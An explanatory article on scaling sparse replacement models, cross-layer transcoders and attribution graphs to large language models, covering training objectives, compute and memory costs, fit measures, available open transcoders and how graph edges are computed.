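# Scaling sparse replacement models and attribution graphs to large language models

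## What sparse replacement models are and why model size matters

A sparse replacement model is a copy of a language model in which researchers have replaced some of the parts that are hardest to interpret with substitutes that do nearly the same job using units people can understand. It is called sparse because only a few of those units are active at a time. An attribution graph is a diagram, made from such a copy, that shows which units led to the next word in a given text. Both come from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour. Researchers developed these methods on small language models, mostly between 2023 and 2025, and still disagree about how much they reveal in large, general-purpose models.

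### How a transformer predicts the next token

The models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

The computation starts with a lookup. Each token has its own list of numbers, or vector, and this vector begins the *residual stream*, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer has two parts. *Attention* carries information between positions, so that the position of "Jordan" can receive the information that "Michael" came just before it. The *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) then processes each position on its own. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding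 AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the effect of layer ℓ on the stream h as

h_ℓ = h_ℓ₋₁ + Attention_ℓ(h_ℓ₋₁) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h′_ℓ is the stream after attention has made its addition. Since layers only ever add, the vector at the end equals the original token vector plus every contribution made along the way. From that final vector the model computes a score for each vocabulary token, the *logit*, and converts the logits into probabilities. Tracing an output back to its causes relies on this arithmetic, because one can split a sum into its terms.

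The MLPs make this difficult. An MLP consists of *neurons*, often thousands of them. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the incoming vector, passes it through a nonlinear function (the simplest one turns negative values into zero) and adds its own fixed output vector, scaled by the result. Most neurons in language models don't respond to just one recognisable thing, so a researcher can't explain an output by listing the neurons that fired.

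### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) examines a one-layer language model with 512 MLP neurons. One of these neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages web browsers send) and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron *polysemantic*. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts have to share dimensions.

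Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this happening in networks small enough to inspect completely. They trained a network to compress five input properties of differing importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the properties were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each property was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Because these directions overlap, one active property also produces faint traces of its neighbours. But when properties are rare, neighbours seldom occur together, and a nonlinear step can filter out most of the traces. An n-dimensional space has only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of *nearly* right-angled directions grows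 exponentially with n, so larger spaces can hold far more properties in this way.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to real language models. Elhage and colleagues said so about their toy networks, and four years later Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a network with a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only for A, the average prediction loss (lower is better) is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the loss drops to ln 2, about 0.7, so training favours the mixed neuron. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, say that nobody has measured how much each possible cause contributes in a trained model.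 Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, argue that suitably filtered neurons may not need a learned replacement.

The methods that follow can work even if much of this doubt is justified, because they need only a weaker assumption. They assume that, at any moment, a few directions from a large set are enough to describe what a layer is doing.

### Describing a state versus replacing a computation

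A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that re-expresses a layer's activity in a larger set of units, with few of them active at once. Researchers call each learned unit a *feature* and hope that it stands for one readable concept. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion samples of activity from their 512-neuron layer and studied one with 4,096 features in detail. Training pushes on two things at once. If h is the layer's activity, ĥ the autoencoder's reconstruction of it and zᵢ the activation of feature i, training minimises

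‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term penalises differences between the copy and the original. The second, weighted by λ, keeps most features at zero by penalising total feature activity.

An autoencoder gives better terms for describing a network's state at one point, but it doesn't explain how the network got from one state to the next. Suppose a researcher has autoencoder features for an MLP's input and output, and wants to know which input features drive a given output feature. The input features act through the MLP's neurons, and how strongly those neurons respond depends on everything else in the text. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda give an example of this problem in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. An experiment on one sentence might show that a "Polish surnames" feature before the MLP activated some feature after it, but not whether English surnames do the same in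 other sentences, or whether Polish surnames sometimes fail to.

Their remedy is the *transcoder*. It has the same shape as an autoencoder, but it learns to produce the MLP's output from the MLP's input x:

‖MLP(x) − transcoder(x)‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The transcoder can then replace the MLP, and its features become steps in the computation. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output. An earlier feature's direct contribution to a later one is therefore its activation on the text multiplied by the dot product of its decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector. The activation changes from text to text, but the dot product is fixed after training, so a researcher can compute it from the weights without running any text. Dunefsky and colleagues used a similar method to compare one early feature of the small model GPT-2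 with the whole vocabulary. The best-matching tokens included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", which suggests a feature for mostly Polish surnames.

Shi and colleagues point out that this fixed overlap is a property of the transcoder, and that it describes the language model only as far as the transcoder approximates the real MLP. Studies disagree on whether transcoders approximate as well as autoencoders do. Dunefsky and colleagues found them equal or better on three models, whereas Lieberum and colleagues, who released the Gemma Scope collection of autoencoders, found them worse at six layers of Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Each group may have tuned its own method better. The two methods produce features that are about equally easy to interpret. In a blind test, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 transcoder features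 interpretable, against 38 of 50 autoencoder features. The main argument for using transcoders in circuit work is that they provide connections between features in a form that autoencoders can't.

### Replacement models and a traced prompt

A *per-layer transcoder* covers only one layer, so when a concept persists through several layers, each layer's transcoder has to learn it again, which produces a chain of near-identical features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) therefore used a *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT), whose features read the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

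A *replacement model* substitutes transcoders for all the MLPs in the language model under study, called the *underlying model*, and leaves the attention parts unchanged. The two models agree only some of the time. With Ameisen and colleagues' largest CLT for an 18-layer research model, the replacement gave the same most likely next token as the underlying model on about half of the test prompts. These prompts were fairly demanding, chosen because the underlying model was right but less than 80% confident. Even so, the replacement was far from a faithful copy, and small errors in early layers grow as later layers build on them.

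For any single prompt, researchers build a *local replacement model*. They run the underlying model on the prompt, record which tokens it attended to and how it rescaled its vectors (normalisation), and hold both fixed. Then they add back whatever the transcoder got wrong at each layer. The output now matches the underlying model's exactly, but only on that prompt, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) stresses, because the corrections are specific to it. The corrections would produce this match however bad the transcoder was, so the match is not evidence of the transcoder's quality. Two models can also reach the same answer by different steps. *Mechanistic faithfulness* is the degree to which the replacement model reaches its outputs by the same steps as the underlying model.

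An *attribution graph* shows how the local replacement model produces its output. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the candidate outputs and the corrections, called *error nodes*. Its arrows show how much one node contributed to another. A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so researchers prune it and then group features that play the same role into *supernodes*.

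One of Ameisen and colleagues' examples is the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which the 18-layer model completes with "basketball" at 65% confidence. In simplified form, the graph has two routes:

```
"plays", "sport"  →  "say a sport" features  →  raise basketball, football, other sports
"Michael Jordan"  →  basketball features     →  raise basketball, lower football
```

One route determines that the answer should be a sport, and the other determines which sport. Some features also act on the output directly, without passing through a later feature. Grouping features under a label takes a fair amount of judgement. For example, the "Michael Jordan" supernode contains features for the word "Michael", for the full name and for other celebrities, plus a few that are still polysemantic, including one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan.

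### From 120 million parameters to a production model

Two groups had suggested transcoders without exploring them before Dunefsky and colleagues carried out the first full study in 2024, on models of 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Anthropic published two papers on 27 March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* set out the CLT method, mainly on the 18-layer research model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models and a big step up from GPT-2. *Circuit Tracing* calls Haiku a frontier model, while *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* calls it Anthropic's "lightweight production model".

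Open tools followed within months, though for smaller models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library for drawing attribution graphs and an interactive viewer, demonstrated on Gemma-2-2b (2 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-1b (1 billion). *CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for training CLTs, reports results on GPT-2 and the same Llama model. Open per-layer transcoders exist for larger models, and Shabalin and Piotrowski examined them on Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Barez and colleagues count only a handful of published applications of CLTs, which they attribute to the difficulty of training CLTs at scale.

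### What changes with size

Ameisen and colleagues' CLT for the 18-layer model left about 11.5% of the MLP output unreproduced with 10 million features, while their CLT for Haiku left 21.7% with 30 million. A larger model has more concepts to cover, and whatever the features miss ends up in error nodes that nobody can interpret. Individual units may also matter less in larger models. Shi and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues disabled a neuron that detects French text. Disabling such a neuron raised the loss by 8% in a 70-million-parameter model and by 0.2% in a 6.9-billion-parameter model. That result concerns neurons, so it is only a hint about transcoder features, but it shows how an explanation built from a few units could account for less of a model's behavior as the model grows. However, Ameisen and colleagues also found that Haiku's features often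 stood for richer abstractions than the small model's, so a larger model may give researchers more to find even while they capture a smaller share of it.

Whether the methods stay informative on large models is an empirical question that is still partly open. The answer depends on how quality is judged. Good reconstruction, a graph with few errors and a faithful account of the mechanism are separate criteria, and meeting one does not guarantee meeting the others. A CLT could reproduce every MLP output perfectly on its training text and still have learned a different function that goes wrong on unfamiliar text, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge.

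Both the underlying model and its replacement can limit what a finding shows. The underlying model may be small or weak. A circuit found in GPT-2 may be entirely correct about GPT-2 and still be absent from a model a thousand times its size. The replacement may also reproduce only part of the underlying model, however large that model is. A graph of Haiku describes a model that people used, but it may omit the decisive step or show a different one instead. The 18-layer model and its CLT have both limitations. More features or better training may make the replacement more complete, but learning whether a finding holds in a larger model requires examining that model too.

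## Training a replacement for a larger model and checking its fit

A replacement model is only as complete as its transcoders, and good transcoders for a large model are expensive to train. A group that can't afford to train enough features gets a replacement that misses more of the larger model's computation. The cost of training therefore affects both who can do this research and what they can find.

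### How a cross-layer transcoder computes its output

A CLT has as many layers as the underlying model, each with its own set of features. At one token position, let x_ℓ be the residual stream that enters layer ℓ's MLP and y_ℓ the MLP's output. Ameisen and colleagues compute the feature activations z_ℓ and the reconstructed output ŷ_ℓ like this (the letters here differ slightly from theirs):

z_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

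ŷ_ℓ = D₁→ℓ z₁ + D₂→ℓ z₂ + … + D_ℓ→ℓ z_ℓ

E_ℓ is the encoder, a matrix with one row per feature. Multiplying a row by x_ℓ gives a score, which is high when the stream points in that row's direction. Each feature has its own threshold, and *JumpReLU* sets scores below it to zero, which is most of them, and leaves scores above it unchanged. With a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.4 becomes 0 and a score of 0.7 stays at 0.7. This filters out weak, accidental matches without weakening the strong ones.

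The D matrices are the decoders. For example, D₃→₁₀ holds what each feature of layer 3 adds to the MLP output of layer 10. In a 20-layer model, a feature at layer 3 has 18 decoder vectors, one for each layer from 3 to 20, which can all be different. Ameisen and colleagues found that some features write mainly to one layer or a few, others write strongly to every layer through the last, and most fall in between. A per-layer transcoder keeps only the last term of the sum, D_ℓ→ℓ z_ℓ.

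### What training minimises

Training adjusts the encoders, decoders and thresholds to make this total as small as possible:

Σ_ℓ ‖y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖d_ℓ,ᵢ‖ · z_ℓ,ᵢ)

The first part is the squared reconstruction error, summed over the layers. It trains the CLT to match the MLP output at every layer, rather than only the final predictions. Ameisen and colleagues hope this makes the CLT more likely to follow the underlying model's steps. MLP outputs vary greatly in size from layer to layer, so without a correction the layers with the largest outputs would dominate the sum. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), who describe Google's transcoders for the Gemma 3 models in *Gemma Scope 2*, therefore rescale each layer's activations to a common average size before training.

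The second part is the sparsity penalty. Here d_ℓ,ᵢ is all of a feature's decoder vectors joined end to end, and ‖d_ℓ,ᵢ‖ is its norm. The norm times the activation measures how much the feature writes in total. If the penalty used the activation alone, training could shrink the penalty toward zero without changing the output, by making activations tiny and decoder vectors correspondingly large.

The tanh function is nearly linear near zero and levels off at 1, with tanh(0.1) at about 0.10, tanh(1) at 0.76 and tanh(3) at 0.995. A clearly active feature therefore adds about λ to the loss however strongly it is active, so the penalty comes close to counting active features. The simpler penalty on total activity, which Bricken and colleagues used for their autoencoders, also weakens features that should be active. The constant c determines how soon the penalty levels off, and λ determines how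 much a feature must improve the reconstruction to be worth activating.

In a cross-layer design, a feature that writes to ten layers adds hardly more to the feature count than one that writes to a single layer. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, an Alibaba model with 8 billion parameters and 36 layers. Their CLT used more features in the first few layers than the difficulty of those layers would suggest, apparently because early features can help with every later layer while adding little to the count.

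A practical problem with any penalty is that λ controls sparsity only indirectly. Nobody knows in advance how many features a given λ will leave active, and finding out takes a training run. *TopK* avoids this by keeping a fixed number of the highest-scoring features and setting the rest to zero. Zhuo and colleagues compared the approaches with 32,768 features per layer and 3.2 billion tokens of training. They aimed for 360 active features per token:

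| Method | Active features per token | Reconstruction error | Features that had stopped firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU with a penalty | 452 | 32.2% | 41.2% |
| TopK, 10 features in every layer | 360 | 27.6% | 3.0% |
| TopK, 360 features shared across layers | 360 | 27.1% | 3.2% |

JumpReLU missed the target, and two-fifths of its features were dead by the end of training. This probably reflects the difficulty of tuning JumpReLU more than a flaw in the function. Zhuo and colleagues used a penalty that is built around a target number of features and fades as training nears that target, rather than the tanh penalty above. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) did use the tanh penalty in *The Circuits Research Landscape*, a joint replication by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode, and JumpReLU gave them their best CLTs on GPT-2. They still recommend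 TopK as a solid alternative because it needs less tuning, and each tuning run on a large model takes a lot of compute.

### One transcoder per layer, or one across all layers

The extra decoders give CLT features more parameters on average than per-layer features. In a model with L layers, a first-layer CLT feature has L decoder vectors and a last-layer feature has one, so the average is (L + 1)/2. For the 12 layers of GPT-2, that average is 6.5, or 7.5 vectors per feature including the encoder vector. A per-layer feature has only one encoder and one decoder vector, so the same number of parameters would be enough for almost four times as many per-layer features.

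Lindsey and colleagues ran roughly that comparison on GPT-2, with 131,072 features per layer for the per-layer transcoders and 32,768 for the CLTs. The CLTs generally did better on the replacement score, which measures how much of the influence on an output traces back to the input tokens rather than to errors, but the authors describe the per-layer results as "not dramatically worse". Ameisen and colleagues compared the two at equal training compute on their 18-layer model and found that CLTs were better on some measures and about equal on others. CLTs can perform this well despite the compute their extra decoders require because they need far fewer features.

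Per-layer transcoders are much easier to train, though. A group can train them one layer at a time on whatever hardware is free, while a CLT needs every layer in memory at once and sends more data between GPUs. Ameisen and colleagues split a transcoder's features across many GPUs. Each GPU computes its own features' contribution to the reconstruction, and the GPUs then sum these partial results over the network. A partial result is one vector per token for a per-layer transcoder, but one vector per token for every layer for a CLT, since the features on any GPU may write to all layers. Each GPU does the same amount of arithmetic either way, but a CLT multiplies the network traffic by the number of layers.

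To remedy this, Ameisen and colleagues suggested storing a slice of every decoder vector on each GPU, though they had not tried it themselves. The GPUs then need to exchange only the few active features instead of the full reconstruction. Zhuo and colleagues did this on 128 GPUs and also skipped the arithmetic for inactive features. The time per training step fell from 1.03 seconds to 0.36, and communication time fell by two-thirds.

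Some groups have looked for a design that has the same benefits but needs fewer computing resources. A *skip transcoder* is a per-layer transcoder with an extra linear map from the MLP's input to its output, which handles the linear part of the MLP's behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues found that it lowered reconstruction error on GPT-2 but didn't improve replacement scores. On Llama 3.2 1B it helped overall, but less than a CLT. McDougall and colleagues instead built their CLTs from transcoders they had already trained. They went through the layers in order, picking features from each and discarding later features that closely matched one they had picked, so that the CLT didn't begin with many copies of the same concept. This shortened training, but they still trained CLTs only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models.

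### What training costs

Since each feature needs one encoder vector and on average (L + 1)/2 decoder vectors, a CLT's size is roughly

parameters ≈ features × width × (1 + (layers + 1)/2)

where width is the length of the residual stream vector. Training a network takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token: a multiplication and an addition to compute the output, and about twice as much again to work out the adjustments. So

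operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Ameisen and colleagues published cost estimates for two of Google's Gemma 2 models, which provide a check on this formula:

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 26 | 42 |
| Width | 2,304 | 3,584 |
| CLT features | 2 million | 5 million |
| Training tokens | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| CLT parameters, by the formula | 67 billion | 403 billion |
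| Operations, by the formula | 4.0 × 10²⁰ | 7.3 × 10²¹ |
| Operations, published estimate | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 6.9 × 10²¹ |
| Hours on one H100 GPU, published estimate | about 210 | about 3,844 |

The formula's results are about 5% too high in both cases, which is close enough for planning. The hours are based on the GPU reaching half of its theoretical speed. The larger CLT has more than forty times as many parameters as the model it is meant to explain.

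The second run takes 18 times as much compute as the first, mostly because of choices about the CLT. Using 2.5 times as many features and three times as many tokens accounts for a factor of 7.5, and the model's greater width and depth account for the remaining factor of about 2.4. A CLT for a larger model can keep the same number of features, but it will probably miss more of the model's concepts.

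The largest CLT for Haiku had 30 million features and was trained on about 16 billion tokens. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, is much larger than Haiku, with 80 layers and a width of 8,192. By the formula, a CLT for Llama with the same number of features and training tokens would have about 10 trillion parameters and take about 10²⁴ operations to train. At the efficiency assumed above, that is around 550,000 H100 hours, or a little over three weeks on a thousand GPUs. A large company could afford this, but most academic groups could not.

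Memory could be the tighter limit. Lindsey and colleagues found that a CLT's parameters can stay in a 16-bit format, but the two running averages that Adam, the usual training algorithm, keeps for each parameter generally need 32 bits each. This takes 10 bytes per parameter, or about 100 terabytes for the hypothetical 70B run. That would fill about 1,300 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, leaving no room for activations. Lindsey and colleagues report some success with 8-bit averages, and with a version of Adam that drops one of the two, so this requirement could shrink.

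Software can reduce the arithmetic further by skipping the decoder vectors of inactive features, which add nothing to the output. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that this could cut the operations by a factor of up to half the number of layers, or 40 in the 80-layer example, but they hadn't implemented it. The encoder still has to score every feature to find the active ones. McDougall and colleagues did implement a version, and report that the effective amount of computation then grew in proportion to the number of layers rather than its square. Skipping inactive features doesn't reduce the number of parameters, so the memory problem remains.

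Actual runs can also fall well short of the assumed efficiency. *CLT-Forge* trained a CLT with 65,536 features per layer on the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B, using 300 million tokens. Training took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 GPU-hours. The formula gives about 20 GPU-hours, even though it doesn't account for the computation *CLT-Forge* can save by skipping inactive features. For a first attempt, the formula is probably a lower bound on the compute needed.

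A CLT learns from the inputs and outputs of every MLP, and storing these for a billion tokens of Llama 1B takes more than 130 terabytes, according to Lindsey and colleagues. *CLT-Forge* can compress its stored activations, which reduced the 300-million-token run from about 20 terabytes to about 4 but introduced a 12.5% error in the stored values. Zhuo and colleagues computed activations during training and kept only a temporary pool, from which they drew tokens at random so that each batch mixed many texts. It is unclear how much this mixing matters. Ameisen and colleagues found that results were significantly worse without it, but Lindsey and colleagues found that leaving it out made training less stable and had little effect on the final transcoder.

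### Measures of fit

*Reconstruction error* is the share of the variation in the MLP outputs that the transcoder fails to reproduce. With ȳ for the average output and E for an average over many tokens, the usual definition for one layer is

error = E‖y − ŷ‖² / E‖y − ȳ‖²

A perfect copy scores 0%, and a transcoder that always produced the average output would score 100%. Researchers then average the scores over layers, which can hide large differences between them. In Zhuo and colleagues' version with ten features in every layer, the average was 27.6%, but the error was 5–12% in the first few layers and above 40% in layers 15 to 19. This replacement is therefore least accurate for steps that happen in the middle of the model. Sharing the features across layers moved more of them to the middle, but reduced the error in layers 15 to 19 by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points.

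The average error also falls slowly as features are added. Zhuo and colleagues varied the number of features per layer from 8,192 to 32,768 and found that each doubling lowered the error by about 11% of its previous value. If that trend continued, halving the error would take about 76 times as many features. This is a long extrapolation from the fourfold range they tested, but it suggests that more features alone won't bring the error of a large model's replacement close to zero.

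Error should be reported together with *L0*, the average number of features active per token, because almost any transcoder can lower its error by activating more features, but this makes the explanation more crowded. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of active features cut the error by about 9%. Ameisen and colleagues aimed for an L0 in the low hundreds across all layers because they found by trial and error that this produced graphs they could interpret.

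Features can be hard to understand even when the error and L0 are both low. Nobody can read millions of features by hand, so researchers use a language model as the judge. In McDougall and colleagues' procedure, the judge receives some texts on which a feature is active and some on which it isn't, and writes a short explanation of the feature. It then uses the explanation to pick out the texts that activate the feature from a shuffled list, and the score depends on how often it is right. When McDougall and colleagues applied this procedure to autoencoder features, rarely active ones tended to score higher. Ameisen and colleagues used two other scores based on language models, and both rose as their CLTs grew.

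These automated interpretability scores test whether an explanation predicts when a feature is active, which isn't quite the same as testing whether it is correct. Addition is a rare case where Ameisen and colleagues could check their explanations, because they could run every sum of two numbers below 100 and see exactly when each feature was active. One feature was active when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, but from example texts alone they had thought it represented any sum ending in 5. They expect such mistakes to be more common with vaguer subjects, such as subtly different kinds of refusal.

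Adding features can also make each one too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, and the features became less general as the CLT grew. A larger CLT may therefore reproduce more of the model and score better for interpretability, yet leave the researcher with more narrow features to group together.

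*Top-token agreement* directly tests whether the replacement model can stand in for the underlying model, which none of these measures does. It is the share of tokens on which both models give the same most likely next token. The test is demanding because the CLT has to work on the slightly wrong output of earlier layers, which it wasn't trained on, and because one serious error anywhere can change the prediction.

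Reconstruction error and the match to the original model's outputs don't always improve together. Lindsey and colleagues took skip transcoders for GPT-2 and continued training them to also match the model's output probabilities. The KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which is zero when they are identical, fell from 0.33 to 0.20. Reconstruction error rose slightly, from 22.6% to 23%, and the replacement score dropped from 0.723 to 0.705. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a model built from filtered neurons could match a Gemma 3 model's outputs more closely than transcoders did, despite a much higher reconstruction error. Some of what a transcoder reproduces apparently has little effect on the next token.

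### The 18-layer model beside Haiku

Ameisen and colleagues published fit figures for the largest CLT they trained on each of their two models:

| | 18-layer research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| CLT features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Training tokens for the CLT | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| Training text | pretraining text only | pretraining and fine-tuning text |
| Sparsity penalty λ | the same for every CLT size | higher for larger CLTs |
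| Reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |
| L0 | 88 | 235 |
| Top-token agreement | 50% | no published figure |

The 50% depends heavily on which tokens Ameisen and colleagues tested. The tokens were all correct predictions below the 80% confidence limit, and they came from short passages of the Pile, a public collection of text, excluding its books. Zhuo and colleagues, who scored graphs the same way, list more conditions. The correct token has to be the model's first choice, make up less than one in 10,000 tokens of the training text, and not appear earlier in the prompt. The model's loss on it has to exceed 0.2, meaning its confidence is below about 82%. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, taken from a patent, the model predicts "coupled" after "the optical fiber 104 is optically".

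These filters are meant to remove tokens that are too easy to be informative, such as the second half of a common phrase or a name that the text has just used. Including them would almost certainly raise the agreement. But the filters also remove every token that the underlying model got wrong. On many of those, the model presumably had several near-equal candidates, and a replacement could easily rank them differently. The 50% is therefore useful for comparing replacements on the same tokens, but it doesn't estimate how often the replacement would agree with the underlying model on ordinary text.

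The error is nearly twice as high on the bigger model, but the comparison can't establish that model size is the cause, because the two CLTs differ in almost every row of the table. Some of the differences ought to have helped Haiku's CLT, which had three times the features, five times the training tokens and more than twice as many features active per token. Its higher error therefore suggests that Haiku really is harder to reproduce, but the reason could be its size, the richer concepts it represents, its fine-tuning or the more varied text in the comparison. Anthropic hasn't published Haiku's size, so nobody outside the company can say how much bigger it is.

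Results from other groups also suggest that model size only partly explains the error. *CLT-Forge* reports that its CLTs reproduce 70–80% of the variation in GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, which leaves an error of 20–30%. Zhuo and colleagues' lowest error for Qwen3-8B is 27%. These errors are about as high as Anthropic's on Haiku, or higher, even though GPT-2 is a far smaller model. Each group measured on its own text, so small differences mean little. The obvious explanation is that the other groups put less effort into their CLTs. Zhuo and colleagues' CLT has about 1.2 million features in total and the *CLT-Forge* one for Llama has about a million, compared with 10 and 30 million in Anthropic's.

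A fair test would apply the same training recipe to several sizes of one model family. Gemma Scope 2 comes closest. McDougall and colleagues trained per-layer transcoders with 16,000 and 256,000 features, at the same target levels of sparsity, for every layer of five Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Using the same numbers of features for every model is still debatable, because a given number is smaller relative to a model with more neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski point out that this difference alone can change what kind of features the transcoders learn.

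### What is openly available

Most researchers will never train a large CLT and will work with whatever others have released. The main tool is circuit-tracer, the library that Anthropic announced in 2025, which draws attribution graphs from ready-made transcoders. A fork of the library on the Python package index, PyPI's *circuit-tracer*, lists transcoders for models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The table combines that list with releases from other groups:

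| Underlying model | Per-layer transcoders | CLTs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M and 1B | yes | yes |
| Gemma 3 4B, 12B and 27B | yes | none in Gemma Scope 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | yes | yes, with 426,000 or 2.5 million features |
| Llama 3.2 1B | yes | yes |
| Qwen3 0.6B and 1.7B | yes | yes |
| Qwen3 4B and 14B | yes | none listed |
| Qwen3 8B | yes | yes, for the base model |
| GPT-OSS 20B | none listed | yes |

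The Gemma 3 entries come from Gemma Scope 2. Its autoencoders and per-layer transcoders cover the whole Gemma 3 family, up to 27 billion parameters, but its CLTs stop at 1 billion, according to the model card, Hugging Face's *Gemma Scope 2*. The "full coverage at scale" promised in Google DeepMind's (2025) announcement therefore doesn't extend to CLTs. The suite also includes versions for the instruction-tuned models, which are useful for studying a model as people use it in conversation. Using these transcoders in circuit-tracer requires a second, experimental backend that is slower and less memory-efficient, according to PyPI.

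Transcoders for Qwen3 cover the most complete range of model sizes after Gemma. Per-layer transcoders are available for Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, although Shabalin and Piotrowski call the Qwen transcoders in their comparison weak. For CLTs, bluelightai's *Qwen3 Cross-layer Transcoders* (2025) covers the 0.6B and 1.7B models, and Zhuo and colleagues released theirs for the 8B base model in November 2026. The largest model on the list with a CLT, by parameter count, is OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B.

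A group whose model isn't on the list can train its own transcoders. *CLT-Forge* handles the whole process, from storing activations to labelling features, and passes the finished CLT to circuit-tracer, which draws the attribution graphs. Its largest reported run is on Llama-3.2-1B. Anthropic has kept its training software private, so the open tools are reconstructions based on its published descriptions.

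Above 27 billion parameters, most open releases are sparse autoencoders, which can't take the place of an MLP and so can't be used to build a replacement model. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts features and attribution graphs, lists sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.3 70B and for Olmo 3 32B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. The same is true of newer models. Neuronpedia's *Qwen3.5-27B* shows features from Qwen Scope, which Alibaba released in May 2026, and these are also autoencoder features from the residual stream.

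## Building an attribution graph and scoring its coverage

Once a model has transcoders, researchers can draw an attribution graph for any prompt without further training. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, an 18-layer model receives "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completes the invented acronym with "DAG". A graph of this prompt should show where each letter came from, and two scores measure how much transcoder errors leave unexplained.

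### Nodes and edges

The software first builds the local replacement model for the prompt, holding every attention head's weights and the scaling factors constant and adding back the transcoder's errors. Each feature gets one node for each token position where it is active. Each layer also gets one error node per token position, so a ten-token prompt in a 20-layer model has 200 error nodes. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph explains how the errors arose.

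The graph also needs output nodes. The open library circuit-tracer (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) uses the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if those cover 95% of the probability. It also accepts the difference between two logits as the output, which is useful for finding out why a model ranked one word above another.

The strength of an edge is the activation of the source multiplied by a linear weight:

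edge(s→t) = z_s · w(s→t)

w(s→t) = Σ_ℓ e_t · (J_ℓ→t d_s→ℓ)

Here z_s is the activation of the source feature s, d_s→ℓ is its decoder vector for layer ℓ, and e_t is the encoder vector of the target feature t. The sum runs from the source's layer to the last layer before the target's, since anything the source writes later can't affect the target. For a per-layer transcoder, the sum has only one term. If the source is a token or error node, the token's vector or the error replaces the activation times the decoder vector. If the target is an output node, e_t is the direction in the residual stream that raises the output token's logit.

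J_ℓ→t is a matrix that carries a vector from the source's position and layer to the target's. It sums over every route between the two that doesn't pass through another MLP. At each layer along a route, the vector either stays at its position in the residual stream or goes through an attention head, which transforms it and copies it to a later position, scaled by the recorded attention weight. Suppose a feature for "Digital" has an activation of 2, a head at the final position attends to "Digital" with a weight of 0.6, and the head's transformed vector has a dot product of 0.5 with the encoder vector of a "say D" feature. The edge is then 2 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6. On another prompt, with an attention weight of 0.1, the edge between the same two features would be 0.1. A graph therefore describes a single prompt, even though the transcoder's weights never change.

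### Why the edges add up

A feature's *pre-activation* is its value before JumpReLU is applied, which is the dot product of its encoder vector with the residual stream. The residual stream is the sum of the token's vector and everything the earlier layers added. Each MLP output in that sum splits into the features' contributions and an error. Attention weights normally depend on the text, but if they are held constant, an attention output is a weighted sum of residual stream vectors from the layer before, which split in the same way. Multiplying by constant scaling factors preserves this split.

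If one continues until only tokens, features and errors are left, the result is a list of vectors that add up exactly to the target's input. The dot product of a vector with a sum equals the sum of the separate dot products, and each of these is one edge. So

pre-activation of t = Σ_s edge(s→t)

apart from constant bias terms, in transcoders that have them. If the "say D" feature gets 0.6 from "Digital", 0.5 from a feature for being inside an acronym and −0.2 from error nodes, its pre-activation is 0.9.

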